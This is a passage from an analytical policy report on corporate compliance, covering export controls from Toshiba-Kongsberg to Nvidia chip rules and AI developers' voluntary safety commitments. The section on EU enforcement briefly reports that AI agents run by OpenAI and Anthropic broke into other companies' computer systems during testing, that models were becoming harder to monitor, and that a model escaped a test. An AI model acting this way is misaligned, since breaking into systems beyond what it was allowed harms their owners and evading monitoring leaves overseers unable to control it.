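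Companies advise their own governments on export limits. In the United States, they sit with officials on technical advisory committees. These committees can only advise, but they help the Commerce Department choose the technical thresholds that determine whether a product needs a licence, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

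### The Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sales

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, arranged to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines that could shape ship propellers nine metres across. The machines could control movement along nine axes at once, and CoCom's rules barred the export of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told MITI that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and also misled its own government. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised as drilling equipment. The two sales were worth about $28 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

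American officials believed that smoother propellers had made Soviet submarines much quieter. Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. In one, the US Defense Department inferred them from the quieter submarines. In the other, an employee of a small trading company that had helped arrange the deal reported it to CoCom. MITI at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The Tokyo District Court found in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) that those involved in the sale had agreed to destroy documents and send the ministry a false report.

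The judges fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. It was too late to prosecute the 1981 sale, so the case covered parts and software that the company sent in 1984. The machines sold in 1981 were worth about 4.1 billion yen, roughly 2,000 times the fine. The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty by barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million in sales.

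If Toshiba Machine earned the same profit margin on the illegal sales as on the sales it lost, the export ban would have deterred it only if it had expected at least a 28 per cent chance of being caught. It probably expected a much lower chance, since MITI normally took a large company's word for what was in a shipment. The damage to the parent company's reputation is harder to estimate. Two senior Toshiba executives resigned, and some American politicians wanted to keep Toshiba's products out of the United States.

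Japan then raised its penalties, made attempted violations a crime and gave MITI clear authority to restrict exports for security reasons. The NOMOS Corporation reports that the ministry increased its export control staff from 40 to 103 and that nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. Many companies became more cautious than the law required. Exports to the Soviet Union fell by about 20 per cent, and some manufacturers avoided Soviet trade altogether, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*. They lost little business by doing so, because the Soviet Union accounted for only 1.3 per cent of Japan's trade, compared with 38 per cent for the United States. American officials doubted that companies would remain as cautious once American pressure eased.

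A company's compliance committee is weak evidence that it complies with export controls, because at least one Japanese company used its committee to evade them. In the early 1990s, executives at Mitutoyo, which makes precision measuring equipment, set up an "export management committee" that looked for ways around the controls. Toki and Lieggi (2008) describe a program, code-named "CoCom", that made the company's machines appear less accurate than they were, so that they seemed not to need a licence. Lieggi reports that in 2007 Japan banned all of Mitutoyo's exports for six months and some of its products for a further two and a half years, and that four executives received suspended prison sentences.

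### Supercomputer limits, 1992 to 2006

The United States set its export limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which officials calculated from a computer's design. An operation on 32-bit numbers counted as two thirds of an operation on more precise 64-bit numbers. A company needed a licence to export a computer above the limit, but it usually got one, so the limit worked more like a trigger for review than a ceiling. In 2001 the Commerce Department approved 15 of 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more.

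From 1996, the government sorted countries into four groups. The table shows the limits for the group that included China, Russia and India, and the general limits that applied before then.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users | The main study behind the change lacked evidence |
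| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Officials had not defined their key terms |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Inadequate justification |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Inadequate justification |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Inadequate justification |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Officials relied on inaccurate claims from the industry |
| February 2006 | Replaced by 0.75 weighted teraflops | No record of how officials chose the number |

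The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about a decade. Much of this increase was unavoidable. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the civilian limit of 1996 would have covered many home computers. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a limit of 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 would have had to reach 112,000 by January 2002 to keep pace. The actual limit was 70 per cent higher.

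Technical progress also made it easier to get around the limit. By 1999 engineers had built systems of up to about 70,000 MTOPS by linking ordinary machines, a method called clustering. GAO concluded in 2000 that clustering made controls on individual computers ineffective. But clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that they didn't match a single powerful machine.

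It is hard to say how much industry pressure contributed to the 1996 rise. The government relied on a Stanford University study, which used information from computer companies and concluded that nobody could control the spread of machines below certain speeds. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The number of licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, which left companies with much less licensing work. But American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries concerned, according to GAO's summary of related testimony, also titled *Export Controls*.

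GAO couldn't properly judge the 1999 rise either. In testimony the following February, it complained that officials had called computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. Clustering was a stronger reason for the two rises in 2000, although the president's reports to Congress did not discuss it. It was part of the justification for the January 2001 rise, which President Clinton announced ten days before leaving office. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted that clustering would spread computing power, but said officials still hadn't assessed what foreign militaries could do with faster machines.

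Industry pressure is clearest in the 2002 increase in the export limit, which began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, a lobbying group. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take China's business unless the government raised the limit. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked this by contacting the ten companies that the president's report had named as makers of such servers. Only one, Unisys, was producing them in May 2002; others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make them. Japan, the other main exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001.

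The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply. Its officials told GAO that the industry had already made its case informally. In its reply to the audit, the department said it had consulted other agencies and allied governments and had considered clustering as well as individual machines. The State Department admitted some shortcomings but still thought clustering had made effective control impossible. The limit would probably have had to rise eventually, so the industry may mainly have brought the increase forward by a year or more.

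The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS left little for the government to control, since computers at or below it could meet 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the market and their view of what they could control, rather than military uses, had determined the limit.

The United States also raised its limit without the consent of the other Wassenaar members, whose limit was still 28,000. American companies could then sell faster computers without a licence than their foreign competitors could. In December 2002 Wassenaar's members raised their own limit to 190,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). In 1993 Japan protested when the United States loosened a supercomputer agreement between the two countries, but then raised its own limit part of the way. In both cases, a shared limit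 became hard to maintain once the country with the most powerful industry had loosened its own.

By then almost everyone agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure, and a joint working group of officials and industry representatives evaluated the options. The replacement for MTOPS, Adjusted Peak Performance, multiplies the number of 64-bit calculations a computer can make per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed 2.5 trillion calculations a second on an ordinary machine, but only 0.83 trillion on a vector machine. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since 2002, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence.

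Some companies broke the rules even as the limits were loosened. After the 1996 change, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military, which could be difficult without intelligence that only the government had. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. In China, a distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer to a military research institute without a licence. American officials could do little to check where exported machines went, because the Chinese government controlled the timetable for visits. By 2002 they still had more than 700 checks to make.

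### The dispute over intrusion software

Industry pressure can also correct a badly written rule. In 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control tools for making and operating intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer works. They wanted to stop spyware companies from supplying repressive governments. But defenders use similar tools, and a researcher who found a dangerous flaw might have needed a licence to explain it to a software maker abroad.

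In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the Wassenaar control on intrusion tools and received more than 200 comments, many from security companies that objected. The government didn't put the proposal into effect and took the complaints back to Wassenaar, with security industry specialists advising its delegation. In December 2017 members exempted work on reporting flaws and responding to attacks, but kept the control on intrusion tools. The exemptions saved the companies paperwork and also removed an obstacle to fixing unsafe software.

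### AI chips from 2022 to 2025

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In October 2022 the United States therefore required a licence to send China chips that were above two limits at once. One was on the speed of the connections between chips (the interconnect), at 600 gigabytes a second. The other was on processing performance, at 4,800. This second figure is

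performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

The Nvidia A100, then a common chip for training AI, makes 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 (312 × 16). The table compares it with Nvidia's later chips.

| Chip | Performance score | Interconnect, gigabytes per second | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | General sale |
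| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | China, after the 2022 rule |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | General sale |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | China, after the 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | China, after the 2023 rule |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | General sale, later licensed for China |

Nvidia slowed the interconnect on the A800 and H800 but kept their processing performance. This was legal because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both interconnect speed and processing performance. It also left China with very capable chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models.

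In October 2023 the United States dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 chips under export controls. The new rule combined the performance score with performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. At the density of Nvidia's H20, a chip needed government clearance if it scored 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored 2,368. Nvidia had cut the chip's processing performance to about 15 per cent of the H100's, but the H20 could move data in and out of its memory faster than the H100. The rule didn't measure memory speed, which is useful when a finished model is answering questions.

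The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, this time because of its memory and interconnect speeds. Nvidia, which had lobbied against such limits, stopped shipping the chip and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. None of the arms-control cases offers such clear evidence of a company obeying a costly limit. But national law compelled Nvidia to obey, and it had no vote it could have used to block the change.

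The administration soon began to loosen its rules. In May 2025 it reversed a Biden-era policy that would have restricted chip exports to many other countries. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). Under that deal, the government that set the limits would earn more if the companies sold more chips to China.

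That December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and Republican senators. He told reporters that Nvidia could no longer offer China weakened chips because customers there wouldn't accept them. The company needed a higher limit because redesigning its chips to meet the existing one would no longer work. Congress was planning to drop restrictions on chip sales from the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg described as a win for Nvidia's lobbying, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China despite objections* (2025). Six senators responded with a separate bill that would have blocked licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months.

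### The H200 and the argument over Chinese competition

About a month after Huang's visit, the Trump administration approved exports of the H200 to China on conditions that included keeping enough of the chips available in the United States. The H200 had nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. Lobbying probably helped Nvidia, but some members of the administration shared Huang's view that a ban would strengthen Chinese chip makers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

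The computer industry made much the same argument in 2001, when few foreign competitors had anything to sell. Huang's version is stronger because Huawei and other Chinese companies do make AI chips, but those companies would want to improve their chips whether or not Nvidia sold in China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued the opposite in January 2026, saying that American sales would themselves help China's chip industry. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so a ban would do it little harm and might hold back its rivals.

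Nvidia disclosed in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products that the United States had licensed. By December, Nvidia had announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Sales can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to a company's compliance with export limits.

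In 2023, two American allies, Japan and the Netherlands, followed the United States in restricting exports of machines for making advanced chips, but they did not adopt all of the American chip rules. The United States also applies its rules directly to foreign chip factories by claiming authority over certain products made with American technology. It could not expect the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control group, to act, because Russia is a member and can block any decision.

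### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

Smugglers have supplied China with chips that Nvidia could not legally sell there. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

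Companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Export rules apply mainly to the movement of chips, so a developer may be able to use chips it can't import by renting them abroad.

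The hearing on 3 December 2026 was largely about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. American officials were investigating whether it had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024, and that Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. But Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that in November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. He told the senators that his statements had been truthful and that he couldn't recall when he had learned of the ban.

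Huang also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This may be true, but whether Nvidia suspected a customer depends on how hard it looked. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" after a closed session two days earlier, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast also thought Nvidia had probably kept export controls suited to a video game chip maker long after its products became important to national security. The investigations were still open when Huang testified, and he denied wrongdoing.

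Nvidia has since strengthened its compliance, much as Japanese companies did after the Toshiba affair. It has appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and introduced software to help detect smuggled chips, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Huang said the government sets policy and Nvidia must obey it, whatever the outcome. That week, he was still asking Congress not to ban all chip sales to China.

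### Redesign, pressure and breach under a compute ceiling

Lawful redesign means obeying the wording of a limit while giving up as little as possible. If an international body capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP, a company that had planned a larger run could stop just below the cap and use the remaining compute for later training that the rule counted separately, or for running the model longer on each answer. The cap would still change the company's plans, as the chip rules changed Nvidia's, but it might not reduce the danger that governments cared about.

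The body would have to revise its measure quickly when this happened. The United States took a year to close the gap that allowed exports of the A800 and H800, and another 18 months to restrict the H20. Companies with seats on a technical committee could help the body spot such gaps, but they would also know about the gaps before anyone else and might prefer to leave them open.

Companies with cheaper chips would probably keep asking for a higher cap on training compute even if technical progress made the existing cap less safe. Export limits went up partly because fast computers had become ordinary goods. But a body that capped training compute because it was worried about a particular ability would have to lower the cap as training methods improved. If better methods halved the compute needed for that ability every year, a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train at the start would take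 only 10^25 three years later.

Companies would have much of the evidence in that argument. U.S. law required presidents to justify each rise in the supercomputer limit, and GAO's audits exposed weak justifications, but the limit kept rising. In the Tokyo case, the judges said Toshiba Machine should have pressed its government to relax CoCom's rules instead of breaking them. Such lobbying is legitimate, and it produced a better rule on intrusion software. An international body could benefit from it if its own staff checked the companies' claims before members voted.

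Outright breaches have often involved subsidiaries, trading companies and distributors, so the main manufacturer could claim it hadn't known. A frontier developer would find that harder to claim, because it plans its own training runs and pays for the chips. But it could still place work with a partner abroad or rent computing power through another company. If the rule punished only violations the developer knew about, the developer would have a reason not to ask what its partners were doing. Making it responsible for all computing power used on its behalf would remove much of that reason.

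## Have AI developers kept to the rules they helped write?

AI developers have usually followed their own rules when that meant publishing a safety plan or testing a model. They have complied less when a rule would have opened them to outside scrutiny, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to stop development. Nearly all of these rules govern how a company works. They contain few ceilings, and each company sets its own.

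### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises after talks with President Biden's officials. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They would also reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and report on what their models could do. The last two promises were to research AI's harms to society and uses such as detecting cancer.

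None of this limited how large or capable a model could be. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company whose models never surpassed its rivals' had no obligations under it.

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with 4. The table shows some of the questions on which companies did best and worst.

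| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It reports which uses of its models are inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Its testing covers every risk named in the promises | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
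| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies did best where a promise suited them anyway. Telling the public what a model can do is also a way to advertise it. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies got no points for it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its results for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

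A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish how they carried out their commitments. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security details private. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The promises were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers.

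The scores' biggest weakness as evidence of acceptance is that they don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against about 40 per cent for the rest. Membership itself helped a company show that it shared information about risks, but that question is worth only about three percentage points. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored well above those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the companies closest to the drafting may have had the least to change.

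### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risk below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

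The companies promised a capability limit, but each decided how strict its own would be. One company could set its threshold at a model that might help kill a thousand people, another at a model that might help kill a million, and both would have kept the promise. Each company also chose the tests and judged the results.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Around that time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed eleven published policies, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. One of those ten was only a draft, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which missed its own deadline for finishing it and published a final version in August 2025.

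Four more companies signed after the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update adding new signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight without published policies included IBM and Samsung as well as all three Chinese signatories. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, so the deadline probably had some effect.

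The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged companies by more than whether they had published a document. In February 2025 it concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the commitments, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Outsiders struggle to tell whether AI companies follow their published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The commitments were often too vague to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. An outside review could help, and *Third-party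 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's first safety report weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and was honouring its promises, and nobody had the job of settling the dispute.

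### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it spells out how developers can meet the broad duties in the AI Act, which is law.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with about a thousand participants, including AI developers, businesses that use AI, academics and civil society groups (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, criticised as privileged access. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and said it met their needs (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

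The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess, but the third made it optional. The final version, published in July 2025, kept a shorter mandatory list of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also required companies to look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights. Companies had lobbied for a narrower Code, but it is hard to tell how much this contributed to the change.

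The safety chapter works much like the Seoul pledge. A company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. But it must also send its framework and risk assessments to the EU AI Office, which can question them. It also needs independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

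The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. None of China's leading developers is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act, because companies that don't sign the code of practice must show their compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

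xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it objected to the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore accepted the duties written specifically for the most dangerous models and rejected the ones that affected where it got its training data. A company may resist a rule that threatens its ordinary business more than one that sounds more dramatic.

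### What the EU has enforced so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal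 talks with the office. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

A harder test of the reporting rules came in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computer systems during testing. An official said both companies told the Commission about these incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November, Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture, ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

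On 6 November the Commission therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters that developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, fines would do little to close some of the gaps, as with the missing reports under the Montreal Protocol.

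The companies may also have a legal defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although companies might dispute where that exemption ends. A limit on training would need to apply before release, because any breach would happen long before then.

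The AI Office also has few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter summarised by Uuk complained that the most demanding duties still depended on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build up its ability to check them.

Fining an American company would also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened to retaliate. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how companies manage AI risks, said the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Reports up to early December mention no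 fines on developers of general-purpose models and no orders to withdraw a model. It is still early for a new regulator, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence of whether companies would pay a fine or obey such an order.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the frameworks that companies later promised in Seoul followed a similar pattern. Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and could change it with its board's approval. It had more control over the policy than any company could expect to have over an international rule.

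The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. This could have been a very demanding limit, because Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

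In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to apply its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model's weights. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

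Anthropic's promise to pause had included an exception since October 2024. The company could consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival was about to develop an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its safety goals.

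Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards by itself. These are serious reasons. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, a less careful one may build the leading model.

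Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, understood the change but saw it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic also no longer promises to stop when rivals are close behind. Such a promise is most useful in that situation, because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing.

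Anthropic's position fits an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same explanation. The change shows that Anthropic won't promise to stop alone, but not what it would do under a rule that bound everyone.

Anthropic remains a signatory to the Seoul commitments and the European Code, both of which rule out going ahead with a model whose risks the company can't reduce to an acceptable level. Its new policy doesn't necessarily contradict them, since each company decides what is acceptable and could judge a model by how much risk it adds to that of models rivals have already released. Under that standard, the acceptable level of risk would rise each time a competitor exceeded it.

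### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord runs to two pages, including the signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and release frontier models:

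1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems are fixed.

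None of the four layers sets a level of compute or capability at which a company must stop. A company that finds a fault has to correct it, but the accord sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to halt training in the meantime. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

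On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates for the first steps. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and, according to CNA, "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The dates make it easier to spot a company that does nothing, but a company could meet them all without changing its plans for any model.

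The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing safety controls, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported. If the Forum writes those standards, the companies will have a large say in what their auditors look for. The standards may be practical, because the companies' engineers know the systems best, but they could also have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care audits, which checked management systems and not pollution.

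The Forum's membership also doesn't match the accord's list of signatories. Of the six companies that signed, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were Forum members at the end of 2024, but xAI and Nvidia were not. Microsoft and Amazon belonged to the Forum but did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

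### How far up the scale of acceptance?

| Rule | Ceiling on compute or capability | Who checks | Furthest step companies have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Nobody officially | Obeying the cheaper parts |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Set by each company | Nobody officially | Publishing a framework, for 12 of 20 companies |
| European Code, 2025 | Set by each company | EU AI Office | Answering a regulator's questions, with fines possible |
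| Anthropic's policy | Set by Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | Adding safeguards before release |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Auditors hired by the companies | Signing and agreeing on dates |

Companies have come closest to the fifth step, inspection and penalties, under the European rules, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they signed the Code. These rules provide almost no evidence about the fourth step, obeying a limit that requires a major sacrifice. Several developers paused work over safety concerns in 2026, but on terms they set themselves.

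Some companies may have signed a rule because it had no penalties. Meta refused the European Code, which a regulator uses to judge compliance with the law, and then signed the accord, which nobody can enforce. But Microsoft signed the Code and refused the accord, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed both. They probably signed the Code because the AI Act already applied and the Code offered an easier way to comply. An international body might therefore get more signatures for a detailed rule if governments had already made the underlying duty compulsory.

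## What limits do AI developers now say they would accept?

Anthropic wants an American law that would let a government agency stop a company from training or using a dangerous model. OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Neither company has said how capable its models could become before it would have to stop. Both held back some of their work in 2026, but they decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and both kept releasing new models.

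### Calls for a slower pace

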